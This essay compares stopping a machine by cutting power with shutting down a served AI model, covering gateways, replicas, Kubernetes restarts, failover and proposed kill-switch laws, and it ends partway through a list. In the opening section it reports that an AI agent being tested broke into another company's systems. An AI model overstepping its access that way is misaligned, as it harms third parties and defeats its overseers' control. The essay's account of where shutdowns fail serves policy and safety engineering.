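# Cutting Power to a Machine and Shutting Down Distributed AI Software

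## What it means to stop a machine and to stop a served AI model

An emergency stop is a control that lets one person halt a dangerous machine with a single movement, usually by pressing a red button on a yellow background. Politicians in the United States want something similar for artificial intelligence, usually called a "kill switch". Calls for one grew much louder in the summer of 2026, after an AI agent being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Nearly two years earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a bill that required one (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). How well the comparison with machines holds depends on what happens inside each kind of system when someone orders a stop.

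A press forms metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a sheet. Suppose the ram starts down while a colleague's glove is still underneath, and the operator hits the red button. The controls cut power to the ram, and a brake stops it. Everyone nearby can see that the ram has stopped. The button stays in, and the ram will not move again until someone releases the button and then, as a separate step, restarts the press.

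The other stop took place on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received a US government export-control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers as a result, while its other models kept running. One of the two disabled models had reached hundreds of millions of users. An engineer who receives an instruction like that can't look at a ram to see whether it has stopped. She has to decide what to change, on which computers, and how she will know that it worked.

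### The machine

Machines injure people with energy, which may come from the electricity supply, compressed air, hydraulic pressure or a raised weight. The actuator is the part that turns this energy into movement. In its standard for emergency stops, ISO (2006) defines it as a "power mechanism used to effect motion of the machine". Engineers also use "actuator" for the part of a button that the hand pushes, but here it always means the part that moves the machine. On the press, the actuator is whatever drives the ram, and the hazard is the ram's movement while someone is in its way.

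The same standard distinguishes the emergency stop device, which a person operates by hand, from the emergency stop function, which is everything the device sets off. A single human action must be enough to start the function. The standard's list of hazard sources includes malfunctions, unsuitable material and human error, but also normal operation, as in the example, where the press was working properly.

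An emergency stop button usually doesn't cut power to the whole machine, though people tend to imagine it does. *Emergency stop halts a hazardous movement*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a dangerous movement and can leave the rest of the machine powered, from emergency switching off, which removes the power completely. The standards sort stops into categories by when the power is cut. The simplest is what the safety consultants Bumpus and O’Donovan describe as "immediate removal of power to the machine's actuators".

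According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand at the place where it began. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the later edition, applies to machines regardless of the form of energy they use, but it exempts those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Such an exemption makes sense for an electromagnet holding a steel beam over a walkway, because the beam would fall if the power were cut. Engineers aim for a safe state, a condition with no unacceptable hazard, and for most presses that means no power at the ram.

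### One request through a served model

A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. People can copy the weights like any other file, and they do nothing while they sit on a disk. Inference means running the weights on an input to produce an output. Serving a model means keeping enough computers ready for inference that customers get answers whenever they ask. Providers seldom publish much about how they do this, but research papers and a few company reports describe the same main stages.

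Suppose a wholesaler pays its suppliers with the help of an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a model and uses tools to carry out the actions the model chooses. The program around the model, known in the industry as the harness, runs on a computer the wholesaler owns or rents. Each evening the bookkeeping system writes the day's invoices to a queue, a list of jobs that is still there if the program working through it crashes. The agent takes the first invoice and assembles a prompt from its instructions, the invoice's text and a description of the available tools, one of which makes bank transfers. It sends the prompt over the internet with a credential, here a secret key that identifies the wholesaler as a paying customer.

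The request arrives at a gateway, the service's entry point. A large service has many gateways. In the design in *KVCompass* (2026), each region has several, and the nearest one receives the request and forwards it to a computer in the same region or a distant one. *SkyWalker* (2025) describes a load balancer, the component that distributes requests among computers, with at least one copy in every region. The copies are needed because a single central balancer would add delay for distant users, become a bottleneck, and be a single point of failure. Somebody could stop the whole service from a single point of failure, but engineers have put a good deal of work into removing such points.

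Some customers never use the provider's own interface. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company serves Claude through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three families of chip.

The load balancer now picks a replica, which is one of many running copies of the same model, any of which could answer. *Vesta* (2026) describes the basic layout as a front-end scheduler and a collection of GPU instances, each hosting one replica (GPUs are the processors that do most of this work). The weights of a big model don't fit on one chip, so a replica is itself a group of processors that have to work in step. Anthropic, for example, splits its models across tens of chips or more. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's production system, which splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and then chooses a worker based on how busy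 each one is and which of them has already processed the same opening text.

An orchestrator, software that starts, places, stops and replaces processes across many computers, adjusts the number of replicas through the day. According to *WarmServe* (2025), serving systems create new instances when requests surge, and to save time they keep copies of models nearby or fetch them from other servers. An orchestrator will also normally replace a replica that crashes or is killed, unless someone has first lowered the number of replicas it is set to maintain.

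Inside the replica, the model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then produces the reply token by token, a phase called decode. To avoid repeating work at every token, the replica keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the tokens so far. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), the memory this takes for one request grows in proportion to T × L × d, where T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers in the model and d the width of its internal vectors. *Vesta* reports 10 gigabytes for a single request of 64,000 tokens on one model. A replica also handles many requests at once, and a new request can join while others are partway through, so killing a replica to end the wholesaler's request also ends other customers' requests. Some services run prefill on one instance and decode on another, so a single request occupies both.

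After each step, the worker checks whether the reply is complete. Meanwhile, the front end streams the finished tokens to the wholesaler, so part of the reply leaves the provider's computers before the rest is generated.

When the reply ends, the cached keys and values usually stay, because the next request may begin with the same text. GPU memory is too small to hold all of them, so operators spread the cache over several tiers. In Alibaba's system these are the GPU's memory, the server's ordinary memory, a remote cache and a storage system called 3FS. Some of the cached data from a finished request may therefore sit on a computer that never ran the model.

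The reply in this example contains a tool call to pay supplier A a specified amount. The model has no connection to the bank, so the harness reads the tool call and sends the transfer, using a second credential that the bank issued and the model's provider has never seen. The harness then adds the bank's response to the history and sends the next request. As *SMetric* (2026) points out, the model keeps no state between requests, so the agent resends the whole history every time. The next request may therefore go to a different replica, although operators often prefer the same one to reuse its cache. Anthropic calls its own routing "sticky" because it has a similar tendency.

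In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that the harness holds the agent's memory and can run anywhere, so it can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. He estimates that a harness takes 20 or 30 lines of code. That is plausible for a bare loop that calls a model and runs its tools, but an agent that pays real invoices would need much more. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop. This is harder to accept as it stands, because in the example the bank could end the payments by cancelling one credential.

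A 2025 fault at Anthropic illustrates how many separate things the word "model" can cover. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Google's cloud on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. During those two weeks, customers who requested the same model by the same name could reach differently configured servers, depending on which platform they used. Because this was a careful repair of a quality problem, its duration doesn't indicate how fast the company could withdraw a model in an emergency. In June 2026 it announced the withdrawal of two models on the day the order came.

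### Why people compare the two

The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* quotes Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana telling the Senate that "a kill switch is basically an emergency shut-off." His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have one. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill on 16 September 2026. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul was arguing against the whole bill, but he also identified a real gap in the analogy, because a press is a distinct object and everyone knows what its button stops, whereas it is less clear what an AI kill switch should cover.

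Other texts, including the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives and the European Union's AI Act, with its stop button, use similar language. California has moved furthest towards requiring a test. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), they would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. They would also require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down.

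Reporters and researchers have been more skeptical of the image. In September 2026, Axios wrote in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that "there's no single plug to pull," because powerful systems run across many computers. The same month, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has "one big switch" for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is more aspiration than reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible.

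Nitzberg's factory example is too simple, though. The red button on a press stops that press, or only its dangerous movement, and often leaves the electronics on. A useful comparison has to use the stop controls that safety engineers actually build, which stop less than a master switch would and come with more conditions.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, traces the idea of a kill switch to the shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. It also points out that people can intervene in an AI system at many levels, from a chip to a network connection, and that the party with control at a given level need not be the model's developer. In the wholesaler's case, at least three parties have such control: the provider, the wholesaler and the bank.

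### Four questions about any stop

To compare stopping a press with stopping a served model, one has to know what each stop cuts off, what state results, how to check that state, and whether it lasts.

On the press, the stop cuts the power that drives the ram. A served model has a dozen possible stopping points along the path of the request, and an order to "shut down the model" doesn't specify which to use. The provider could cancel the wholesaler's key, close the gateways, stop the replicas, switch off the chips or delete the weights. The wholesaler could stop the agent, and the bank could refuse its transfers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that current proposals leave several things dangerously unclear, including what a kill switch shuts off.

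The same power cut can leave a system in different states. A ram that loses power may be held by a brake or may fall. When a replica loses power, the agent using it may be between two payments, or it may have sent one and be waiting for a reply.

To check that something has stopped, someone has to be able to observe it. The press operator can look at the ram, and an engineer can measure the voltage at its drive. A provider can count its own running replicas, but that count doesn't include the agent on the wholesaler's computer or any message on its way to the bank. Feldgoise and colleagues raise a similar question for policymakers when they ask how anyone will evaluate and verify an intervention.

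A latch keeps the press stopped, and a rule requires that releasing the latch not start anything. The served model may not stay stopped, because its orchestrator routinely restarts anything that stops running, other servers hold copies of its weights, and tomorrow's invoices are still in the wholesaler's queue.

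## How removing power stops a machine

The emergency stop button on a large machine interrupts a small control current, typically at 24 volts, rather than the motor's current. By convention, safety circuits let the machine run only while the control current flows. Stopping the machine therefore doesn't require a signal to get through, and a severed cable or a dead power supply has the same effect as pressing the button.

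### From the button to standstill

A lathe, for example, spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A motor turns the spindle, which is the shaft that holds the metal. An electronic unit called a drive supplies the motor with the current it needs for the chosen speed.

When the operator hits the button, the force of the hand pulls apart two sets of contacts, each in its own circuit. Designers use two circuits so that a single short circuit can't keep the machine running. Both circuits lead to a safety relay, a switching unit in which electromagnets hold the output contacts closed as long as current arrives from the button. If either circuit opens, springs pull the output contacts apart, which engineers call "dropping out".

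In the traditional arrangement, the relay's outputs feed two contactors, heavy switches wired in series in the motor's supply. They also need current to stay closed, and opening either one cuts the supply.

On many newer machines the mains supply stays connected, and the drive withholds the motor's power electronically, a function called safe torque off (STO). A drive converts mains electricity into direct current and stores some of it in capacitors. Six power transistors then switch that current on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor's rotor. STO blocks the signals that switch the transistors, so there is no rotating field and no sustained torque, even if the capacitors are still charged. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes an arrangement in which an external safety relay triggers STO by switching off a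 separate 24-volt supply to the drive. A failed transistor can't easily restart the motor, because a steady current through the windings doesn't create a rotating field. If two transistors fail at once, a motor with permanent magnets may jerk through part of a turn, but it won't keep turning.

According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, safe torque off (STO) is cheaper and faster because it doesn't require external contactors or interrupting the supply voltage. IEC (2016), the international body for electrical standards, added requirements for STO when it revised IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

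At this point nothing drives the spindle, but it is still turning. Friction in the bearings or a brake slows it. Many industrial brakes follow the same convention as the button. Springs press the brake on, and an electromagnet holds it off only while current flows through it.

Two kinds of device provide the confirmation. Each contactor has a small feedback contact, mechanically linked to the main contacts so that it can't close if they have welded together. The safety relay blocks any reset until both feedback contacts have closed, so a welded contactor shows up at the next attempt to start. The feedback contacts confirm only that the power is off, and the spindle may still be spinning. A standstill monitor checks the spindle itself, either with a speed sensor on the shaft or by measuring the small voltage that a coasting motor generates.

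### When the power goes

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to when power leaves the actuators.

| Stop category | How the motion ends | Power to the actuators | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: the machine coasts, or a mechanical brake stops it | Off at once | Yes |
| 1 | Controlled: the drive slows the machine | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Yes |
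| 2 | Controlled: the drive slows the machine | Stays on | No |

"Uncontrolled" means only that no drive governs the deceleration. In Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a drive maker's summary of the standard, the choice between categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The American standard NFPA 79 has the same three categories. Control Design's article on that standard, *How machines stop in emergency situations*, calls emergency stops category 1, which is narrower than the international rule.

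According to the manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the safety inputs on the IRC5 robot controller start a category 0 or category 1 stop, depending on the configuration. Some of those inputs come from sensors that detect a person near the robot, so a stop can begin without anyone pressing a button.

European law places less emphasis on when the power is cut. Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Machinery Directive, requires that once the dangerous movement has ended in a normal stop, the energy supply to the actuators driving it "must be cut off", to keep the machine from moving again. An emergency stop device must "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and the designer can choose any sequence that achieves this.

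The Directive also allows an operational stop that leaves the actuators powered, but then "the stop condition must be monitored and maintained." Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, call disconnecting the motor's energy the simplest way to protect someone who reaches into a machine. They add that this is often impossible, for example when a worker has to clear a fault or set up a job while the machine runs. In a monitored stop, the drive holds the axis in position while a safety function keeps comparing its measured position with the intended one. If the axis drifts too far, the safety function removes the power. This kind of stop therefore lasts only while the drive and its monitoring are powered and working.

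The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027 and repeats both rules almost word for word. A 2026 amendment aligned the Regulation with the EU's AI Act, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document on that amendment gives the same starting date.

The Regulation changed the wording on lost connections. The Directive requires a machine with wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals. The Regulation instead requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation, which allows for machines on which an abrupt stop would be the more dangerous response.

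### A spindle that stops sooner with the power on

Suppose the lathe's spindle and workpiece together have a moment of inertia J of 0.5 kg·m². Moment of inertia measures how hard it is to change the speed of something that rotates, and it grows with the mass and with the distance of the mass from the axis. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the angular speed ω is about 314.2 radians per second. The energy in the rotation is

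E = ½Jω² = ½ × 0.5 × 314.2² ≈ 24.7 kJ.

A one-tonne weight would gain about as much energy by falling 2.5 metres.

A constant torque τ that opposes the rotation brings the spindle to rest after a time t = Jω/τ. With the power off and only 2 N·m of bearing friction,

t = 0.5 × 314.2 / 2 ≈ 79 seconds.

If the drive instead brakes the spindle with 50 N·m,

t = 0.5 × 314.2 / 50 ≈ 3.1 seconds.

The 79 seconds is how long a lathe with no mechanical brake takes to come to rest in a category 0 stop. The spindle makes nearly 2,000 more turns and is still running at about 1,500 revolutions per minute after 39 seconds. In a category 1 stop, the drive brakes the spindle, which makes fewer than 80 turns. The drive does this by running the motor as a generator, which takes energy out of the spindle and either turns it into heat in a resistor or returns it to the mains. Cutting the power immediately disables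 this brake, so the category 0 stop takes about 25 times as long on this machine, although it looks more drastic. Schneider Electric accordingly presents STO as protection against an unintended start, not as a way to stop a motor.

The difference matters most for the lathe's door. If an operator could reach a dangerous part before the risk has ended, the European Union's regulation requires a guard that stays locked until then. After a category 0 stop, this lathe's door would have to stay locked for well over a minute, which is plenty of time for an operator to open an unlocked door and reach in.

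Category 1 also has a drawback, because it relies on the drive to do the braking. Suppose the designer sets a timer to remove the motor's power 4 seconds after the stop command. Normally the spindle is already at rest by then. If the drive has failed and keeps driving the spindle at full speed, the spindle coasts for another 79 seconds after the timer removes the power. It then takes 83 seconds to stop, 4 seconds longer than if the power had been cut at once.

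Most designers would probably accept those few extra seconds in a rare failure in return for saving about 75 seconds at every normal stop.

A spring-applied brake of 50 N·m would avoid the trade-off, because cutting the power would apply it and stop the spindle in about 3 seconds without the drive. But each stop from full speed would wear the brake's linings and put 24.7 kJ of heat into them. Friction also varies with speed and temperature, so engineers measure stopping times on the finished machine as well as calculating them.

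### Why standstill is a definite state

The spindle's energy changes at the rate P − τω, where P is the mechanical power the motor delivers and τω is the rate at which friction removes energy. Once the stop has made P zero, friction keeps removing energy as long as the spindle turns, so the spindle can only slow down. It starts with a known amount of energy, and dry friction doesn't approach zero as the speed falls, so the spindle stops within a time that an engineer can calculate beforehand. After that, it has no source of energy to start turning again, and static friction holds it against small disturbances.

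The argument relies on four properties of the machine:

1. The hazardous movement depends on one supply of energy, and the stop cuts that supply.
2. The energy already stored in the moving parts is finite, and it runs down.
3. A person or a sensor at the machine can observe standstill directly.
4. Standstill persists without any further command.

The control program is not in this list. The spindle stops whether the program is correct, has crashed or is under an intruder's control, as long as the program can't restore the power. An engineer can therefore establish that the stop works without understanding everything the software might do.

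Engineers have to design these properties into machines. A lathe may use electricity for the spindle, compressed air for the door and oil pressure for the chuck that grips the workpiece. In that case, "one supply" means one stop function that acts on each source in the right way. Where machines work together, the European Union's directive requires the stop controls to be able to stop all the related equipment too, if its continued operation could be dangerous.

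### Loads, clamps and stored pressure

All of Werner and colleagues' example circuits require the machine to be safe when its drive has no power. Quite a few machines do not meet this requirement.

Cutting power to a hoist can let its load fall, because gravity still acts on it. While the motor holds a load still, its torque balances the weight. If the torque disappears 0.2 seconds before the brake grips, a freely falling load drops about 20 cm and reaches 2 metres per second. The controls should therefore apply the brake before removing the torque. This sequence may not be possible after a sudden loss of mains power, so the brake must grip quickly enough by itself. The European Union's regulation requires that no moving part or piece held by the machine fall or fly off when the power fails. It also requires designers to prevent dangerous drift after a part has stopped.

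The lathe has a similar problem with its chuck. If oil pressure keeps the jaws closed and the emergency stop releases that pressure along with the motor's power, the chuck lets go of a workpiece that is still turning at nearly 3,000 revolutions per minute. The designer can keep the clamp pressurised until the spindle has stopped, or use springs to close the jaws and oil pressure to open them. Lifting magnets also need a way to hold their load when power is cut, such as a backup battery or permanent magnets.

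A machine that has stopped moving can still hold a dangerous charge in its drive's capacitors. A drive with 1,000 microfarads of capacitance at 560 volts stores ½CV², or about 157 joules, enough for a dangerous shock. After someone disconnects the mains, the voltage takes nearly two minutes to fall to 60 volts through a 50-kilohm discharge resistor. The charge isn't visible during that time, so detecting it takes a meter. If someone uses only Safe Torque Off (STO), the mains stays connected and keeps the capacitors charged.

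A hydraulic accumulator is a vessel in which compressed gas keeps oil under pressure. One litre of nitrogen at 200 bar can do about 14 kJ of work as it slowly expands to twice its volume, more than half the energy of the spinning spindle. Unlike the spindle, a sealed accumulator loses very little energy over time, so it can move a cylinder hours after the pump has stopped if a valve opens or leaks. The stored energy is finite, but someone has to block it or release it.

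The standard described in BSI's *Safety of machinery. Prevention of unexpected start-up* covers starts caused by gravity, compressed springs, and outside influences such as wind. For example, a gust may push an unattended outdoor gantry crane along its rails, so the crane needs to be clamped to the rail as well as disconnected from power.

Some machines need power to be safe. Certain high-speed rotors float in magnetic bearings, and if the bearings lose power while the rotor is spinning, it drops onto its backup bearings at full speed. One solution is to let the coasting motor generate electricity for the bearings until the rotor has slowed. An extraction fan that removes toxic vapour should usually keep running when the process it serves stops. If rollers have caught someone's arm, they must open as well as stop. The European Union's directive allows an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard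 movements", and it doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where one would prevent the special measures that the danger requires.

These cases make the stopped state harder to specify, though it can still be defined precisely. The designer has to list every store of energy and decide whether to hold, drain or supply each one, and in what order. A physical machine usually has few enough stores that the designer can find them all by inspection. If the machine is dangerous without power, the designer has to define a different state that is safe and maintain whatever supply that state needs.

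### Isolation and lockout

An emergency stop protects people from a movement that is happening or about to happen, but it doesn't make the machine safe to take apart. Anyone can release the button, and the mains may still be live even while it is pressed. The drive manual *Safety Function STO* warns that STO does not galvanically isolate the motor from the drive's direct-current circuit. Only transistors that have stopped switching separate the two, with no physical gap, so the motor's terminals can still carry a dangerous voltage.

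For maintenance, the European Union's regulation requires a way to isolate a machine from all its energy sources. The isolators must be lockable if reconnection could endanger someone, or if a worker can't check from every accessible point that the energy is still off. For a small machine with a plug, pulling the plug is enough, provided the worker can see from every accessible point that it stays out. Workers must also be able to release any remaining energy without risk.

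Maintenance workers use those isolators in a procedure called lockout. A worker shuts the machine down, opens each isolator, fits a padlock and keeps the key. If five people are working on the machine, each adds a padlock, and nobody can restore the power until all five have removed theirs. The worker then lowers any raised load, bleeds the accumulators and waits for the capacitors to discharge. Before touching anything, the worker checks with a meter that no voltage remains and presses the start button to confirm that the machine doesn't start.

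A lockout is a stronger guarantee than an emergency stop that a machine will stay stopped, because restarting it requires the keys carried by the people at risk. After an emergency stop, someone who doesn't know that a colleague is inside the machine could reset and restart it.

### The controller stays on

The machine's controller, the computer that runs the machining program, reads the sensors and sets the drives' speed, keeps its power through most of these stops. STO withholds power from the motor but leaves the drive's electronics running, and contactors in the motor's supply don't cut the controller's power. The program may pause when the controller registers the stop, but the controller continues to execute instructions.

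The controller stays powered so that it can keep track of the tool's position, record what triggered the stop and show the operator what has happened. The safety electronics need power to monitor standstill and keep the door locked. Even the isolation rules in the European Union's regulation let some circuits stay connected, for example "to hold parts, to protect information, to light interiors", if the designer takes special steps to protect the operator.

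Emergency switching off, which protects people from electric shock, cuts more of the supply and may also shut off the controller, just as power-off buttons in data centres shut off computers. According to Kollmorgen, it results in a category 0 stop, and if a machine can't tolerate one, the designer has to protect people in another way, such as by keeping live parts out of reach.

An emergency stop therefore keeps a machine's software from moving the machine but leaves the software running. This works because the software can injure someone only through the actuators, and the stop sits between the two. Under the European Union's regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. For machines whose behaviour changes through learning, the regulation also requires the control system to keep them within a "defined task and movement space", which limits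 the machine's actions rather than its software's computations.

If a controller keeps running while the motor has no torque, the axis can lurch when power returns. Many position controllers demand more force the longer an axis stays away from its target. Without torque, the axis can't close the gap, so the demand builds up until the drive can act on it. Kollmorgen includes a requirement that the stop function signal its status to the control logic where applicable. With that signal, the controller can clear the accumulated demand and match its target to the axis's actual position.

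## Stopping a model served from many data centres

An operator can stop a lathe and leave its software running, but stopping a served model means stopping the software itself, which has copies running in many data centres. The company has a stop command for each part of the serving system, and an engineer can work out what each command stops and what remains.

| Part | Stop command | What ends | What survives |
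|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways and access rules | Refuse requests for the model, or from a particular key, account or region | New requests through those gateways | Replies in progress, batch jobs already accepted, the replicas, and internal use that bypasses the gateways |
| Load balancer | Take replicas off the routing list | New work for those replicas | Open connections, and replicas on other balancers' lists |
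| Replica | Terminate its processes | Its inference, its loaded copy of the weights, and the cache in its GPU memory | Text already sent, caches elsewhere, and the orchestrator's target number of replicas |
| Prompt and key-value caches | Delete the entries or let them expire | The time saved on repeated text | The model's ability to answer, and the history on the customer's computer |
| Orchestrator | Set the number of replicas to zero | The replicas, after a delay, and their automatic replacement | The stored weights, and orchestrators in other regions |
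| Stored weights | Delete the files, or withdraw permission to read them | New replicas from that store | Replicas that have already loaded the weights, backups and other copies |
| Copies hosted by cloud partners | Ask the partner to revoke access | Requests from the partner's customers, once the partner acts | The partner's stored weights, and its replicas until it stops them |
| Copies held by others | None that the developer can give | Nothing | Everything |

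The gateways are the obvious place to start, because a single rule there can block every customer's requests for a named model. But the rule can use only the information that comes with a request, usually the key, account, model name and network address. It also doesn't affect traffic that bypasses the gateways, such as prompts that the company's own engineers send directly to a replica.

Providers still run some shared components in front of their models, despite their work to remove single points of failure. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini models use. According to Google Cloud, the change raised error rates for every Gemini model on its Vertex AI platform, in several US regions and at the global endpoint, for one hour and 58 minutes. The disruption was accidental and the models didn't fail completely, but it suggests that a provider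 can interrupt a whole family of models from one place without changing any of the replicas.

Deleting the caches does very little. The next request takes longer and gets its answer anyway.

Deleting the stored weights may not stop replicas that are already running. A replica copies the weights into GPU memory when it starts and typically doesn't need the file again, so it goes on answering requests after the file is deleted. The deletion takes effect only as replicas crash or the operator replaces them, because the new ones have nothing to load.

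### Ending one process

Kubernetes is an open-source orchestrator that many companies use. It runs programs in Pods, each of which is one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need) on the same computer. A program called the kubelet starts and stops the Pods on each computer, following instructions that it gets from a central API server. In version 1.37, according to Kubernetes, deleting a Pod sets off the following steps:

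1. The API server records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away, and the Pod's status changes to "Terminating".
2. If the Pod's designer has supplied a clean-up command, the kubelet runs it. This uses up part of the 30 seconds, and a command that is still running at the deadline gets 2 more.
3. The main process in each container receives SIGTERM, a signal that asks a program to finish. Meanwhile, Kubernetes marks the Pod as not ready, so load balancers stop sending it regular traffic.
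4. At the deadline, any process still running receives SIGKILL.
5. The API server deletes its record of the Pod.

A program can respond to SIGTERM by completing its work and closing its files, or it can ignore the signal. It can't ignore SIGKILL, because the operating system ends the process directly. Sending SIGTERM and then SIGKILL therefore resembles a category 1 stop, with a controlled phase followed by a forced one. SIGKILL works whether or not the program is behaving correctly, like removing the power from a motor.

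The default grace period of 30 seconds may be too short for a language model. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds. If the deletion comes just as the reply begins, the replica produces 1,500 tokens before SIGKILL arrives, and the customer never gets the last 500. An operator can set a longer grace period to avoid broken replies, but stopping the replicas then takes longer.

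How much longer depends on three times. Let p be the time a command needs to reach every site, r the longest time any current reply still needs, and g the grace period. If the company only closes its gateways, and no queue feeds the replicas from behind them, the last inference ends no later than

p + r.

If the company terminates all the replicas at the same moment, the limit is

p + min(r, g).

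With p = 60 seconds, r = 10 minutes and g = 30 seconds, closing the gateways could leave the model running for 11 minutes, and terminating the replicas reduces that to 90 seconds.

These estimates are for a system that is working normally. If the kubelet restarts while it is waiting for a process to end, the full grace period starts again. Helper containers called sidecars receive SIGTERM only after the main containers have ended. A replica of a large model may consist of several Pods on several computers. Killing one Pod usually stalls the others, because they work in step with it, but each stalled Pod keeps its share of the weights in memory until it ends.

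An engineer can force a Pod's deletion by setting the grace period to zero. The API server then removes the Pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that anything has ended. Kubernetes warns that the Pod "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely," so although this is the fastest command and looks like a category 0 stop, it gives the weakest evidence that the Pod has stopped.

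Cutting the lathe's control cable would stop the machine, but a Kubernetes Pod keeps running when its control connection fails, because the order to stop never reaches the kubelet. According to the engineering blog ahmet.im, an engineer can then either leave the Pod listed as "Terminating", possibly indefinitely, or force the deletion and risk leaving the Pod running on the disconnected computer.

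### Why a killed replica comes back

The kubelet restarts containers that stop. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives the default restart policy as "Always", which applies even when a program exits without an error. If a model server shut itself down in response to an internal instruction, the kubelet would start it again. When a container keeps failing, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. At five-minute intervals, it makes nearly 300 attempts a day.

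Deleting the whole Pod gets around the kubelet but not the controller above it. The usual controller for identical Pods is a ReplicaSet, which compares the number of Pods that exist with the number desired. Kubernetes describes it as "creating and deleting Pods as needed to reach the desired number". If the desired number is 40 and an engineer deletes 10 Pods, the ReplicaSet starts 10 more. Kubernetes' *ReplicationController* describes an older controller that does the same.

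The replacement Pods are nearly identical to the old ones but have new identifiers. An engineer checking a list of ten old Pods could confirm that all ten were gone, even though the service would return to full capacity once the new Pods had loaded the weights.

Orchestrators pose a similar problem to the lathe's position controller, which keeps commanding force while the motor has no torque. Both act on a stored target, so someone has to change the target as well as stop the machine or software. For a ReplicaSet, that means setting N, the target number of copies, to zero. An autoscaler may raise N again when traffic grows, and some deployment tools regularly reapply a stored configuration that contains the old number. The engineer has to make the change in whichever of the ReplicaSet, autoscaler or stored configuration overrides the others.

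Switching off the orchestrator instead would be a mistake. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Pods continue to run when someone stops the kubelet, and nothing would then be responsible for stopping them.

Failover can move work to other sites when one loses power. At 7:00 a.m. on 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's europe-west2 region, in the United Kingdom, lost power. By 7:09, according to Google Cloud, routing systems and customers' own applications had begun moving work to the other two. Dataflow, a data-processing service, sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Kubernetes clusters that spanned the zones added computers in those that still had power. At 8:40, after power had returned, cluster managers started rescheduling compute jobs in the affected zone.

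If someone had cut that zone's power to stop a service, many services would have kept running in neighbouring zones, and others would have resumed later that morning. The outage also made a lasting stop harder to achieve. For over an hour, customers' Dataflow jobs in the zone weren't running, but customers couldn't cancel them until the zone was back.

The failover overloaded the neighbouring zones with redirected work, some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin switching over, and resources that existed only in the affected zone stayed down. Failover may or may not keep a service running, so neither the operator nor someone trying to stop the service can rely on the result. In Delhi four months earlier, a fire had led to an emergency power shutdown of networking equipment at a data centre that Google used. Google rerouted the traffic, and its customers saw slower connections and possibly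 some lost data packets.

If a provider misses a single site when shutting down a model, part of the service can move there instead of stopping. Suppose a provider has 12 clusters of 40 replicas each and sets 11 of them to zero replicas. If the gateways are still open, they send all the traffic to the twelfth cluster, and its autoscaler adds replicas until it runs out of processors.

### Six meanings of "stopped"

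Someone who orders a company to stop a model could mean any of six conditions, and meeting one does not guarantee the next.

1. No new requests accepted. Every gateway refuses the model, but a reply that began a moment earlier can run to its end.
2. No inference running. No processor is running the weights, but thousands of batch requests may be waiting for one to become free.
3. No work pending. No queue holds a job for the model, but the wholesaler's agent may still be making the payments that the last reply called for, or may have switched to another company's model.
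4. No agent acting. Every program that was carrying out the model's instructions has stopped, but an orchestrator somewhere may still have 40 as its target.
5. No restart possible without new authority. Nobody who merely operates the service can start the model again, but the weights are still in storage.
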